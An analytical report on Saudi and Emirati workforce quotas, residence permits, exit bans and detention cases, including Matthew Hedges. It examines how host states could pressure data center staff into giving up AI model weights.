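The Saudi Gazette (2026) reported that inspectors have begun checking compliance with the engineering quota. The quota was previously 25 percent under the Saudi Ministry of Human Resources and Social Development's *Procedural Guide for The Decree on Engineering Profession Saudization* (2024). Okaz reported the project-management decision, as did two lawyers, Qayum and Al Awfii (2026), in *Saudi Arabia announces further Saudisation increases for key professions*. The business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah reported the increase in the quota for technicians in *توطين 35% من 94 مهنة فنية هندسية في القطاع الخاص السعودي* (2026).

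A company with 40 covered engineers, 20 project managers and 60 covered technicians would need:

- 30 percent of 40, or 12 Saudi engineers;
- 70 percent of 20, or 14 Saudi project managers;
- 35 percent of 60, or 21 Saudi technicians.

That makes 47 Saudis among 120 people, or 39 percent. The company has to meet each minimum separately, so it can't make up for a missing engineer with an extra project manager.

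When a quota percentage doesn't produce a whole number, the ministry rounds to the nearest whole number. Its engineering guide, *Guida operativa Decisione sulla saudizzazione delle professioni ingegneristiche* (2026, unofficial translation published by the Italian business association Assolombarda), gives the example of a firm with 51 engineers, four of them Saudi. Thirty percent of 51 is 15.3, so the firm needs 15 Saudis and must replace 11 foreigners. To count toward the quota, a Saudi engineer must earn at least 8,000 riyals a month (about $2,130) and be accredited by the Saudi Council of Engineers.

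The engineering list includes people who keep a data center running, such as specialists in power distribution, electrical wiring and air conditioning, but it has no IT jobs and no job called data center engineer. An employer can't avoid the quota by changing these workers' titles, because the ministry also looks at the work they do. A firm that gives a Saudi's job to a foreigner under another title faces penalties.

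A separate quota covers IT work. In 2020 the ministry listed more than 30 professions, including network engineers, computer engineers, programmers, network technicians and technical support specialists, according to Ajel News' *Over 30 IT professions set for Saudization* (2020). Firms with five or more people in these jobs originally had to fill at least 25 percent of them with Saudis. The ministry has raised many quotas since then, so an operator should check the current rate before planning its staff.

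Other quotas affect support jobs that don't involve operating the machines. Since May 31, 2026, 70 percent of the people in 12 procurement professions, including warehouse managers, must be Saudi, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia begins enforcing 70% Saudization in procurement jobs* (2026). A warehouse manager who controls spare drives or network equipment could let someone tamper with a part before a technician installs it. In April, the Saudi Ministry of Human Resources and Social Development added 69 administrative support professions to those it reserves entirely for Saudis. Most of these jobs would give little access to a data center's protected systems.

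### When a quota puts citizens near the machines

Whether a profession quota forces an operator to give citizens sensitive access depends on how many people in the profession have that access. Of the 60 technicians in the Saudi calculation, 21 must be Saudi and 39 may be foreign. If only 30 of the 60 work inside the machine halls, the company could meet the quota with the other 30 and give no Saudi technician access to the machines.

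A specialist contractor has less room to meet the quota with jobs that don't involve access to the servers. At the 148-person site, all 20 server and drive technicians open the machines. If one contractor employed all 20 and they did the work of electronics technicians, the 35 percent minimum would require seven of them to be Saudi. All seven would have physical access to the servers, because the contractor would have no other jobs covered by the quota.

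The ministry can loosen this constraint by the way it counts engineers, which is across all of a legal entity's locations in the kingdom. A company with 30 engineers in a Riyadh office and ten at a data center needs 12 Saudi engineers in total, and all of them could work in the Riyadh office. A contractor set up for one site has no other office to place them in, so using a separate company for each site can make it harder to meet the quota without giving Saudi engineers access to the data center.

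Small teams can also fall below the threshold. A firm with four covered engineers has no engineering quota, while a firm with five needs two Saudis, because 30 percent of five is 1.5 and the ministry rounds up. An operator could divide the work among several tiny contractors to escape the rule, but that would add links to the contractor chain, where the operator already knows least about the workers, and would probably increase the risk.

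Administrators who can copy model weights may not count toward the Saudi quota if they work from another country. The Saudi ministry calculates the engineering quota from job records in its social insurance database. If it did the same for IT jobs, it would leave out an administrator in California who has no Saudi employment record. Keeping these administrators abroad for security would then also reduce the number of Saudis the operator must hire.

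### Quota penalties as pressure on the company

Quotas may matter more because they put pressure on employers than because they get citizens hired. According to Mondaq, if a firm in the UAE doesn't pay its quota fines, the ministry can stop issuing and renewing its work permits. In Saudi Arabia, a poor Nitaqat grade can have a similar effect. A dispute over hiring citizens can therefore threaten foreign engineers' right to work, and so the operator's ability to run the site.

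Officials also have discretion over the penalties. The UAE regulation lets the ministry decide what else counts as circumvention. It also lets the chairman of the Emirati Talent Competitiveness Council, the body behind Nafis, cancel penalties or allow a firm to pay in installments. The chairman, Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is vice president and another of the president's brothers. A firm has ten days to contest a penalty, and the ministry that imposed it decides the appeal within 20 days.

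An official who wanted a favor from an operator could offer to overlook a hiring shortfall, and RAND lists leverage over a company as one way to steal model weights. Many regulators can forgive fines, though, and nothing in the regulation suggests that the UAE designed this power for use against data centers. An operator can remove most of the pressure by employing a few more citizens than its target requires. At 200 skilled posts, employing 23 Emiratis would let three leave at once without a shortfall.

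Companies also need to retain the citizens they hire. Khaleej Times reported that Alshaya, a retail group, found Emirati staff were leaving partly because of the tasks they were given and the way foreign managers spoke to them. Fewer left after the company trained its managers. At a data center, such training would help the company stay above its quota and retain experienced staff who know the site.

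### The case for localization

Governments in both countries defend localization mainly as a way to give their citizens jobs and skills. Sheikh Mansour said the UAE's ambition is to "give every citizen a career path" (The National, *Sheikh Mansour speaks of 'great pride' at Emiratis in the private sector*, 2026). Without some pressure to hire citizens, employers could fill every post from abroad, often with people who already have experience. A country could then host one of the world's largest AI campuses for decades without training many citizens to run it.

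Unemployment among Saudis fell from 12.3 percent in 2016 to 7 percent in 2024, then rose to 7.2 percent in 2025, according to Arab News. The quotas may have contributed to the decline, but the economy and other labor reforms changed over the same years, so the figures don't show how much. The ministry says the project-management quota should create jobs for men and women and raise the workforce's efficiency. Employers pay part of the cost through higher salaries and training because they are competing for the same qualified Saudis.

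A Gulf government may also reasonably want citizens working in data centers in particular, because the American companies that run them are subject to U.S. control. Washington can restrict their chip exports and services. Under a 2018 law, the CLOUD Act, American authorities can also order them to hand over data they control, even if they store it abroad. Citizens who understand the equipment could tell their government what a foreign operator is doing and keep essential services running if the foreigners left, which the Iranian strikes have made less unlikely.

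From Abu Dhabi's point of view, an American administrator whom Washington could pressure is also an insider risk. Official statements about the quotas rarely make this argument, perhaps because it would alarm the companies the governments want to attract. An operator could address some of the host state's concerns by letting citizens audit the power supply, service records and emergency plans without letting them copy model weights. This would not satisfy a demand to control the models themselves.

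### Whether citizens are a greater security risk

The hiring quotas don't justify treating an Emirati or Saudi employee as a spy. The Saudi quotas also cover dentists, tourism workers and marketing staff, which would make little sense if they were mainly a way to place agents. A government that wants an informant in a data center can also approach a foreigner who already works there.

Citizens could plausibly pose more risk than foreigners, though the quota figures provide no evidence that they have betrayed employers more often. A citizen usually has relatives and property in the country and may have nowhere else to live. He might also help an intelligence service willingly, out of patriotism. The employer may have to rely on the same state for his police record, and the government could use Nafis to suggest candidates.

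Some pressures work less well on citizens, who have no residence permit to lose. An Emirati may also know the courts and officials better than a newcomer, and may have relatives who can intervene. The state can pressure him in other ways, including through his family, but it isn't obvious that these work better than threatening a foreigner's permit.

Access affects the risk to model weights more clearly than citizenship does. If an Emirati accountant swapped jobs with a Canadian administrator, most of the risk would still come from whoever held the administrator's account. An operator that barred citizens from technical work but left that account's access unchanged would still have one person whom the state could force to copy a model.

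## Residence permits, sponsorship and exit bans

A host state can threaten a foreign worker with removal, which would take away his job and often his home, or with an exit ban, which would cut him off from his life elsewhere. An engineer whose children attend school in Abu Dhabi would probably fear removal more. A technician visiting from Texas could tolerate being sent home early, but not being ordered to stay indefinitely.

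### How a UAE residence permit depends on a job

Most foreigners in the Gulf live under some form of sponsorship, or kafala, in which their right to stay depends on an employer or another sponsor. In the UAE, the government's *Cabinet Resolution No. (65) of 2022* gives an ordinary employee a two-year residence permit based on his employment contract. The Federal Authority for Identity, Citizenship, Customs and Ports Security (ICP) issues the permit after other "competent authorities" approve it, and can limit it to one year if the public interest requires this. Workers on one-year permits must renew twice as often, which gives officials twice as many chances to raise difficulties.

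The UAE government's *Federal Law by Decree No. (29) of 2021* (2021) allows the ICP's chairman to cancel any visa or residence permit at any time, not only at renewal, for reasons related to the public interest, which the law doesn't define. The law also applies in free zones, so registering in one to avoid the Emirati hiring quota doesn't protect an operator's foreign staff from cancellation.

A worker who loses his permit gets a grace period of up to six months, depending on his category, before he has to leave. After that, the ICP can fine him up to Dh100 (about $27) a day. His wife's and children's permits can't outlast his, so a family of four could owe up to Dh12,000 (about $3,270) for overstaying by 30 days. The ICP's chairman may waive the fines, so officials can also offer a waiver as a favor.

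The engineer in the hypothetical case could have declined the official's invitation to coffee, but a formal summons would have been compulsory. The 2021 law requires foreigners to show their passports, answer questions about their details and report to the ICP or the police when told to. Since a visit to either can be routine, an employer that hears of one can't conclude that anybody has threatened the worker.

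### Deportation on security grounds

Federal prosecutors and the ICP can each order a foreigner's deportation without a criminal conviction, even if his permit is valid. The regulations allow this whenever the security authorities consider his removal necessary for the public interest, public security or public morals. The order may include relatives he supports. The ICP can detain him for up to 30 days with the federal prosecutor's approval, and the law allows an extension of the same length. He may get up to three months to settle his affairs if he provides a guarantee. He can return only with the ICP chairman's permission.

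Neither the law nor its regulations provide for an appeal to a court against such an order. According to *Deportation from the UAE*, a page on the UAE government's official portal, the person can apply to the residency directorate of the emirate concerned to have the order lifted. He would be asking the administration to reverse its own decision, possibly without knowing what the security authorities held against him. A lawyer should check whether any other UAE law lets him challenge the order in court.

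A government that wants something from a data center would gain little by deporting a worker, because the operator would close the worker's account and the state would lose its insider. Deportation is useful only as a threat, so delayed renewals and short permits suit coercion better than expulsion does. An employer should therefore ask about any unexplained delay.

### Golden visas and premium residency

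The UAE's golden visa lasts ten years and requires no sponsor, so holders who lose their jobs can stay, along with their families. Eligible groups include scientists, specialists and people with exceptional talent in digital technology, and some senior data center engineers could qualify. The five-year green permit also requires no sponsor and is easier to get, but a skilled employee needs an employment contract, a bachelor's degree and monthly pay of at least Dh15,000 (about $4,080) to obtain or renew one.

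Golden visas weaken an employer's control over a worker, which also makes it harder for the state to act through the employer. They offer much less protection from the state itself, because the ICP chairman can cancel them, like other permits. Applicants in the digital technology category also need a recommendation from a government AI council, and holders of a ten-year visa have more to lose if it is cancelled.

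Saudi Arabia's premium residency lets a foreigner live in the kingdom without a sponsor, change employers, and travel without the exit and re-entry visa that other foreign residents need. The authorities can revoke it, so it too gives its holder more protection from an employer than from the government.

### Exit bans in the UAE

An exit ban is a state order that stops a named person from leaving the country. UAE courts impose exit bans in civil disputes, and prosecutors can impose them during criminal investigations. The Express Tribune's *UAE residents advised to check for travel bans before travelling* (2025) lists criminal complaints, immigration violations and outstanding debts among the grounds.

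Debt may be the easiest reason to find for an exit ban, because so many residents owe money to a bank, a landlord or the traffic police. OSAC's *United Arab Emirates (UAE) Country Security Report* (2025), published by the U.S. State Department's security service, warns that even unpaid hotel bills and parking fines can lead to a ban. For financial offenses without fraud, the authorities use bans more often than prison. The ban lasts until the debtor pays. The government may also take his passport, and if he can't work without it, he can't earn the money he owes.

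Human Rights Watch's *UAE* (2021) describes the case of Mohammed Reza Bahar, a 68-year-old foreign debtor who had served prison sentences totaling nearly four months since 2015. He still couldn't settle his debts or reunite with his wife, who was undergoing treatment for advanced breast cancer. His creditors were seeking repayment rather than secrets, but the case shows how long an ordinary financial dispute can keep someone from leaving.

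Data center workers could also break the law while doing their jobs. The U.S. Department of State's *United Arab Emirates Judicial Assistance Information* (2026) warns that filming infrastructure can lead to arrest, a fine or an exit ban. Technicians often photograph cables and equipment to document repairs, and an official looking for a pretext could treat these photos as an offense. An operator can reduce this risk by getting written permission to take photos for work and keeping them off personal phones.

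The UAE government's *Preliminary checks* page tells travelers to check whether they are under a ban before a trip, for example through the Dubai Police app or the public prosecutor. It contains no promise to notify them, so a worker who doesn't check may learn of a ban at passport control. The app may also be less reliable for bans linked to state-security investigations, which the authorities have reason to keep secret.

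A debtor can get a ban lifted by paying or settling with the creditor. A criminal suspect usually has to wait for the prosecutor or the court. Detained in Dubai, a group that campaigns for people in this position, says that landlords' claims have kept whole families in the country and that such disputes can take months. The UAE did not suspend the bans because of the Iranian attacks. In mid-March 2026, *Security Alert* (2026), from the U.S. Embassy in the UAE, told Americans that immigration officers were still enforcing them.

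A worker who loses his job can face removal from the country while also being barred from leaving it. If a dismissed engineer misses a loan payment, for example, the bank may obtain a ban on his departure while his residence permit runs out. An official who offered to resolve both problems would have strong leverage over him.

### Exit bans in Saudi Arabia

Saudi law gives several authorities the power to stop someone from leaving the country. A 2000 law on travel documents lets courts impose a ban, and lets the interior minister do so for security reasons. The ban must be for a fixed period, and the person must be notified within a week, but some Saudis have learned of their bans only at the border. The law deals mainly with Saudi passports, so an employer should ask a local lawyer how far foreign staff can rely on these protections.

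Judges who enforce debts can ban debtors from traveling, and prosecutors can do the same in cases of terrorism, which Saudi law defines broadly. A debtor has to pay or settle to have the ban lifted. A security ban is harder to contest because the ministry that imposed it also holds the evidence.

### Exit permits in Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Qatar

An exit ban applies to one named person, whereas an exit permit system requires a whole class of workers to get permission before each departure. The Gulf states differ in how much of that system they have kept.

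| Country | What a foreign private-sector employee needs to leave | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | An exit permit, valid for seven days | The employer |
| Saudi Arabia | An exit and re-entry visa, or a final exit visa | The state; since 2021 most workers can apply without the employer's consent |
| Qatar | Usually nothing, but an employer may require prior approval for up to 5 percent of its staff | The employer, for those on its list |
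| UAE | Nothing | Nobody, unless the person is under a ban |

Kuwait introduced its current exit-permit rule on July 1, 2025. Before that, workers had to notify the Interior Ministry and needed permission only for absences longer than six months, according to International IDEA's *Employer-controlled exit permits introduced for migrant workers* (2025). Deloitte's *Introduction of an Exit Permit for Expatriate Workers in Kuwait* (2025) explains that they now have to send their employer their personal details and travel dates. People Matters' *No expat exit without a permit?* reported that the head of the labor authority denied that the rule was restrictive. His authority had issued 35,000 permits by the first day of enforcement, according to Arab Times' *35,000 Exit Permits Issued as Kuwait's New Travel Rule Enforced* (2025). That figure suggests that most approvals are routine, but it doesn't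 show how many requests employers refused. Because requests go through a government platform, officials can also see in advance who plans to leave and when.

Saudi Arabia's 2021 reform ended most employers' power to stop foreign workers from leaving the country, but the state can still stop them.

Qatar's remaining rule could cover the most important staff at a data center. If one company employed all 148 people at the site in the earlier example, it could list seven of them, including all four platform administrators. The employer would draw up the list, so a foreign operator could decline to use it.

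### Whether Saudi Arabia has abolished sponsorship

Under the Saudi changes, workers typically have to meet conditions to change jobs, although press reports have presented the changes as the end of kafala. Deccan Chronicle's *Saudi Arabia Abolishes Kafala System* dated the announcement to June 2025. A consultancy's guide, Middle East Briefing's *Saudi Arabia Ends Kafala Sponsorship System*, also declared sponsorship officially over, but it lists the typical conditions as a documented contract, a minimum period of service, clean legal status and an offer from a compliant employer. Domestic and informal workers may not be covered yet.

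The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency that oversees labor treaties, has not certified any abolition. It signed a cooperation agreement with Saudi Arabia in June 2025, and its director-general, Gilbert Houngbo, said the accord would expand protections for vulnerable workers, according to Africanews' *African trade unions want Saudi Arabia probed for worker abuse, racism* (2025). On the same day, global unions filed a formal complaint against the kingdom at the ILO, according to Amnesty International's *Saudi Arabia/UN* (2025).

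The ILO's governing body later declared the complaint receivable, which allows the case to proceed but doesn't decide who is right. Amnesty International reported that the Saudi government had asked the body to dismiss the complaint, citing its reforms. In March 2026, Amnesty International's *Global* (2026) argued that the kingdom had not effectively dismantled sponsorship, and Human Rights Watch's *ILO* (2026) called the system "largely intact." Human Rights Watch also criticized the government for naming an African union leader in its reply, which could deter others from complaining.

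Both groups were campaigning to keep the case open, and their evidence comes largely from low-paid workers. A skilled engineer in Riyadh can probably change jobs more easily than he could in 2020. But the claim of abolition goes too far. Human Rights Watch's *UN Experts Sound Alarm over Saudi Arabia's Abusive Labor Governance System* (2026) lists employers' retention of identity documents among the abuses that UN experts say have persisted. The group found conditions amounting to forced labor on large projects linked to the Public Investment Fund, which also owns Humain. It doesn't mention Humain's data centers, but their builders may hire from the same labor suppliers.

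Even if Saudi Arabia abolished sponsorship completely, the government would still control residence permits and exit visas. A foreign administrator would no longer depend on his employer to stay in the country, but would still need the state's permission.

### Cancelled permits during the 2026 war

The UAE appears to have cancelled residence permits by nationality during the war with Iran. In late March 2026, Iranian residents who had traveled abroad told Iran International, a Persian-language outlet in London, that they had lost their permits and couldn't return. One had taken his family to India, and his non-Iranian relatives could still go back, according to *Iranian expats say UAE canceled their residency visas, leaving many stranded*, WardheerNews' republication of the accounts.

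IMI Daily's *Reports Allege UAE Revoking Iranian Residents' Golden Visas* describes reports that the cancellations extended to ten-year golden visas that Iranians had obtained by buying property. Work and family permits were cancelled first, according to an Iranian expatriate website cited by the Greek outlet Liberal. Iranians still inside the UAE seemed unaffected at that point and were advising one another not to leave.

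The UAE's foreign ministry called reports of changes to Iranians' residency status inaccurate, according to Arab News' *Reports of changes to residency status of Iranians in the UAE 'inaccurate'* (2026). By then, Iran's judiciary had revoked the residence permits of 1,200 Emiratis and given them seven days to leave (Iran International's *Iran revokes residency of 1,200 UAE nationals, judiciary says* (2026)). The judiciary presented this as retaliation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Iran revokes residency permits for UAE citizens in a tit-for-tat*.

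Many of the detailed accounts come from Iran International, which is critical of the government in Tehran, so repetition by other outlets adds little evidence. The Wall Street Journal seems to have found similar cases on its own. *UAE Escalates Crackdown on Iranian Expats Amid Ongoing Conflict*, a summary of the Journal's reporting by the blogger wajeehlion, describes families in Dubai whose relatives lost their visas after decades in the country, and an announced ban on Iranian passport holders entering the UAE. The UAE therefore probably cancelled some Iranians' visas, but there is no reliable total.

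Pakistan's parliament heard in June that the UAE had also deported about 3,500 Pakistanis over social media violations during the conflict (Dunya News, *3,500 Pakistanis deported from UAE over social media law violations*, 2026). In August, Anwar Gargash, a presidential adviser, rejected further claims that workers' visas had been cancelled (Al Amir, *Anwar Gargash denies residency visa cancellation and Iran financial aid rumours*, 2026).

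The authorities also used their discretion generously. They waived overstay fines for people stranded in the UAE by the war, and in June gave them another 30 days to leave or regularize their immigration status, according to EY's *UAE cancels waiver of overstay fines and introduces 30-day grace period* (2026).

None of these reports describes officials offering to restore a permit in return for secrets. But the cancellations make an individual threat more believable, since an engineer who has watched Iranian neighbors lose ten-year visas has little reason to think an official is bluffing. The reports also show that a worker is more exposed while abroad, because the state can cancel his permit before he has packed up his home or collected his children's school records. An operator that recruits most of a team from one country could lose the whole team in a diplomatic dispute.

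### What consulates can do

A consulate can contact a detained citizen's family and help him find a lawyer, but it can't cancel an exit ban or order his release. In March 2026, the U.S. Embassy was still issuing emergency passports in limited cases, but warned that anyone under an exit ban would not get through immigration even with one. It had suspended routine consular services because of the war and told Americans not to approach the building.

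UAE law allows the authorities to hold people in state-security cases for up to 106 days without charge, according to OSAC. The government doesn't routinely tell diplomats about arrests, though detainees can generally phone their embassy. Most visits take place by recorded video call, and some inmates say they are not allowed to discuss their cases. A detained administrator could therefore find it hard to tell a consul that someone had asked him for a password. OSAC adds that the State Department's advisory for the UAE does not include its wrongful-detention warning.

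Consular help is weakest before an arrest. A worker whose renewal is late has no emergency to report, and his embassy will probably advise him to hire a lawyer or ask the immigration office. The help also depends on his nationality, so an Indian engineer at an American company has to turn to India's embassy.

### Three workers compared

The comparison below assumes that all three workers are in Abu Dhabi and that none holds a golden visa.

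| Worker | Effect of removal | Effect of confinement |
|---|---|---|
| American posted for six months | Low: he returns to his job and home | High: the posting has no end date |
| Indian engineer with a resident family | High: the whole family loses its right to stay | Moderate at first, high if he has lost his job or has debts |
| Technician hired through a labor supplier | High: he loses his wages and may still owe a recruiter | High: he has little money for a lawyer and may not hold his passport |

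The American is a posted worker, an employee sent from abroad for a limited time who keeps a job and home elsewhere. He owes little in the UAE, and his employer can replace him if he has to leave. An official would therefore need grounds to stop him at the airport, such as an unpaid bill or a photograph of the site. Confining him would also be risky for the UAE, because his employer would soon notice and could contact the US government. If police did arrest him over a debt, he might have to wait in jail. The British foreign ministry's *Foreign travel advice* warns that people without UAE residence are unlikely to get bail in financial cases.

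The Indian engineer is in much the same position as the engineer in the hypothetical case, because his family's right to stay depends on his permit. An official can put pressure on him without arresting anyone or inventing an offense, by delaying a form that the official is entitled to examine, and the engineer's employer may see only slow paperwork.

The technician depends on a supplier that depends on the state. The ICP can suspend new visas for a sponsor that has broken the rules, so the supplier has a strong reason to cooperate with officials. The supplier may also hold the technician's passport, which the FCDO says some UAE employers ask for even though this is illegal. If a worker fails to turn up, the supplier must report him absent within 48 hours, and a false report could get him in trouble with the immigration authorities. The UK government's *United Arab Emirates Entry requirements*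 explains that sponsors often enter their own contact details on visa applications, so official messages may not reach the technician. An operator can fix this at little cost by checking that each contract worker's visa file lists his own phone number.

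## Detention of foreigners: Matthew Hedges and later cases

Unlike a worker under an exit ban, a detained worker usually can't go home at night, call a lawyer or warn his employer. The UAE and Saudi Arabia have detained foreign students, business owners and tourists for reasons ranging from espionage to old social media posts. The most relevant public case for a data center operator is that of Matthew Hedges, a British doctoral student whom an Emirati court convicted of spying in 2018. He says his interrogators tried to make him spy for them.

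### The arrest and trial of Matthew Hedges

Hedges was writing a thesis at Durham University on the UAE's foreign and security policies after the 2011 Arab uprisings. In April 2018 he went to the UAE for two weeks of interviews. On May 5, at the end of the trip, security officers stopped him at Dubai airport. Some wore plain clothes and others wore black, with masks and guns, he recalled in JURIST's *UK Academic Matthew Hedges on Espionage Charges, Imprisonment in Dubai* (2023). They told him he was under arrest, then that he wasn't, but he had to go with them either way.

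UAE officials held Hedges in solitary confinement in Abu Dhabi. Hedges says they interrogated him for up to 15 hours at a time, made him take stimulants, antidepressants and sleeping pills, and threatened to send him to a secret prison in Yemen or Eritrea. A soldier watched him around the clock. Officials refused his request for a lawyer, according to The Irish Times' *British student says UAE asked him to spy on Britain*.

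Hedges first saw a British diplomat on June 18, more than six weeks after his arrest. The meeting lasted five minutes, and a state security prosecutor and armed guards stayed in the room. Hedges told JURIST that he had to sign a confession before he could see anyone. He says that when the diplomat asked whether he had been tortured, the guards grabbed both men, and he answered only that he had not been tortured physically. A second visit, on August 30, lasted half an hour, again with Emirati officials present.

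Hedges got bail in late October. On November 21, a federal appeals court in Abu Dhabi convicted him of spying for a foreign state and sentenced him to life in prison. In the UAE, a life sentence means a maximum of 25 years, followed by deportation for foreigners. Five days later, the president included him in the customary National Day pardons, and he flew home.

### The Emirati case against him

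The UAE pardoned Hedges but did not withdraw its claim that he was a spy. According to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE statement regarding the status of convicted spy and British national* (2018), the case relied on surveillance by Emirati intelligence agencies, material from his electronic devices, and his own account of how a foreign service had recruited and trained him. Around the time of the pardon, officials showed journalists short video clips in which he appeared to admit working for MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service. Gambrell reported for the Associated Press that Jaber Al Lamki of the National Media Council told them Hedges was "a 100-percent a full-time secret service operative."

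Al Lamki also said Hedges had sought information on subjects including the ruling families, the UAE's military role in Yemen, and how senior Emiratis in government-linked companies rated security threats, according to The National. A researcher writing about Gulf security might ask about all of these subjects, so asking about them does not by itself show that Hedges was spying.

In his filmed confession, Hedges gives his role in MI6 as "captain," but The National pointed out that MI6 is a civilian agency with no military ranks. He later said that he had panicked and told the interrogators what they wanted to hear. The head of MI6 said publicly that he couldn't understand how the Emiratis had reached their conclusion. That denial is weaker evidence against the confession than the mistake about rank, because a spy chief might be expected to deny the claim even if Hedges were a spy.

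Data center staff could face similar accusations because of what they learn at work. A network engineer in Abu Dhabi may know which ministries rent servers and how their network traffic leaves the building. If he wrote some of this down to troubleshoot a fault, a prosecutor could describe his notes as confidential information about the state. The security services would also have his laptop, as they had Hedges's devices.

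### Whether interrogators tried to recruit him

In December 2018, within weeks of his release, Hedges said that the UAE had asked him to act as a double agent in the British Foreign Office, according to the BBC's *Matthew Hedges*. In an interview with The Times, summarized by The Irish Times, he said that officials had offered him leniency if he would spy on Britain and had threatened to take him to a military base to be tortured. He said they demanded that he steal Foreign Office documents, and that he had a panic attack because he had no idea how to get them.

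The threat of torture made this coercion and not just a bribe.

British official findings neither confirm nor contradict this part of his story. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, which handles complaints about British government departments, investigated how the Foreign Office had treated him. Its summary, *Foreign Office missed signs of potential torture of British academic*, doesn't mention any attempt to recruit him, but it records that embassy staff noticed that his voice was shaking, that he avoided eye contact and that he talked about anxiety attacks. These observations support his claim that he was under severe pressure, but they can't show what the interrogators wanted, because he wasn't free to discuss his case.

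The recruitment claim therefore rests on Hedges's word. He made it soon after his release and told much the same story to two news organizations. It also fits what the interrogators said they believed, because a security service that thinks it has caught a foreign agent has an obvious reason to try to recruit him. But the UAE denies torturing him and says it treated him fairly. Hedges was unwell and on medication, and some details of his account have changed. In 2023 he said his solitary confinement lasted seven months, although he had been on bail for the last few weeks before the verdict. A lawsuit he brought in London against Emirati security officials ended in 2024 without a trial that could have tested the two accounts.

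Hedges is probably right that the interrogators made the demand, but it is harder to judge whether they meant it. They may have wanted an agent in London, or they may have used an impossible request to frighten him into confessing, which he did.

The Emirati authorities took Hedges for a foreign spy, whereas an official in the hypothetical case of the engineer in Abu Dhabi would choose an ordinary employee because of his employer's secrets. But such an approach would be easier with the engineer than with Hedges, who had no access to the documents and would have had to return to London to look for them, beyond the easy reach of Emirati police. A platform administrator who lives in Abu Dhabi may already have access to a model, and after his release he would go back to work in the same city as his interrogators.

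The UAE may also have tried to trade Hedges to Britain for Emirati dissidents. The New Arab's *UAE 'demanded Britain swap dissidents' for jailed academic Matthew Hedges* relays a report that Abu Dhabi asked for the swap and that Britain replied that its law didn't allow the extradition of people with asylum. Nobody has confirmed the report. If a state did bargain this way with a data center company, it could detain any employee the company cared about, including one who doesn't work on the servers.

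### How Britain handled the case

The Ombudsman concluded in August 2023 that the Foreign Office had failed to follow its own guidance on detecting torture. British officials knew that Hedges was in solitary confinement for much of his detention, and they saw signs of anxiety and panic on both visits. The Ombudsman found that they should have taken his case to a human rights adviser and that their failure to do so was "maladministration." Middle East Eye's *UK apologises to Matthew Hedges* has the fullest account of the findings.

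The Foreign Office argued that it couldn't raise an allegation of torture without the detainee's consent, because that might put him at greater risk. It also said that the adviser was a contractor who lacked the security clearance for the case. The Ombudsman replied that the guidance allowed officials to act without consent. Hedges could not have freely given or refused consent, because the people he accused of mistreating him were in the room.

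The Ombudsman did not fault the Foreign Office's efforts to reach Hedges. The Foreign Office said its officials had lobbied for access more than 50 times and its ministers another 23. Although the UAE is a close British partner, Hedges had a total of 35 minutes with British diplomats in his first four months of detention, during visits in June and August.

A minister's written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Matthew Hedges* (2023) confirms that the Foreign Office formally apologized to Hedges on August 31, 2023. It also agreed to pay him £1,500 in compensation and to review its guidance. Hedges welcomed the apology but pointed out that he still has a criminal record for espionage.

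Parliament's Foreign Affairs Committee doubted that the Foreign Office had learned much. In April 2023 the committee published an inquiry into how Britain responds when foreign states detain its nationals, and in July the government rejected most of the recommendations. The committee's follow-up report in October criticized an "unnecessarily defensive culture" at the Foreign Office, according to REDRESS, a group that helps torture survivors. JURIST's *UK Commons Foreign Affairs Committee publishes report* (2023) lists failings the committee identified, including poor communication with families and reluctance to act firmly when a state denied consular access.

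Other Britons had reported mistreatment before Hedges. The Ombudsman noted that between 2010 and 2019 the Foreign Office knew of 75 cases in which British nationals alleged torture or mistreatment in the UAE's justice system. That is seven or eight a year, from a large community of residents and a much larger number of visitors. The figure may include false allegations and omits those that never reached British officials.

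### Detention without charge

Emirati criminal procedure requires the authorities to bring a detainee before a prosecutor within 48 hours, but a 2003 law on the state security apparatus, the UAE's domestic intelligence service, allows 106 days in state-security cases. According to Human Rights Watch's *United Arab Emirates* (2026), the head of the service can order this detention without judicial scrutiny if he has reasonable cause to believe that the person is involved in, for example, "activities that undermine the state." This phrase is broad enough for an official to apply it to an engineer who refused to help the government.

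In practice, 106 days may not be the limit. Samuel Peter Oyay, a South Sudanese commentator who ran a private business in the UAE, had been in custody for a year without charge when Human Rights Watch publicized his case in September 2026. Plainclothes security officers had searched his Dubai home for two hours and arrested him in front of his four children. It took his family five months to learn where he was. Oyay had accused South Sudan's government of corruption, and Human Rights Watch believes the UAE is increasingly targeting critics of its foreign allies. The authorities haven't told his family the legal basis for his arrest, so the motive is an inference from his writing and the two governments' close ties.

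Sanhan Ali Sinan, a Yemeni with a work residence permit and a licensed company in the UAE, disappeared in the emirate of Ajman in December 2024. Nearly two years later, his family still didn't know which authority had arrested him, according to The New Arab's *UAE urged to release Yemeni detainee held for nearly two years*. Former detainees told them he might be held over suspected links to Yemen's Houthi movement or Facebook posts about Emirati figures, but the family couldn't verify either explanation. His sister can visit him, but officers end the conversation if she asks why he is being held.

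Both accounts come from relatives or people close to the detainee, and the UAE has not given its own account. Both men had a possible political connection that most electricians and network engineers lack. But a residence permit and a legitimate business didn't protect either of them, and their families could find out almost nothing.

### Old posts and old debts

Saudi authorities arrested Ahmed Al-Doush, a business analyst from Manchester, at Riyadh airport in August 2024 as he was leaving the country with his pregnant wife and three children. They held him for five months without charge and questioned him without a lawyer, according to *British Man Jailed in Saudi Arabia Over Old Tweets*, an article on the Nigerian news site Legit.ng. His lawyer believes the questions were about tweets on Sudan that he had posted in 2018 and later deleted, and about his acquaintance with the son of a Saudi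 dissident living in Britain.

A Saudi court that handles terrorism cases sentenced him to ten years in May 2025, and an appeal reduced the sentence to five in April 2026. Neither his family nor the British government has been able to see the judgment. A UN working group decided in March 2026 that his detention was arbitrary. The Saudi authorities told the group that they had evidence of terrorist crimes, including support for terrorist ideology.

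Legit.ng doesn't name Al-Doush's employer or suggest that the interrogators asked about it. His case matters to a data center because of how little it took to imprison him. An operator who checks a technician's debts and criminal record may not know about a post he deleted six years earlier, but a state that has kept a copy could use it to arrest him whenever that became useful.

Emirati law also punishes speech severely. IHR Advisors' *UAE Cost of Business Report* found that penalties for insulting the ruler or the country's reputation pose a significant challenge for business people, especially foreigners. The report's panel took evidence from rights groups, victims and their families, and business and academic experts, so it was more likely to hear about cases that went wrong than about the many foreigners who work in the UAE without trouble.

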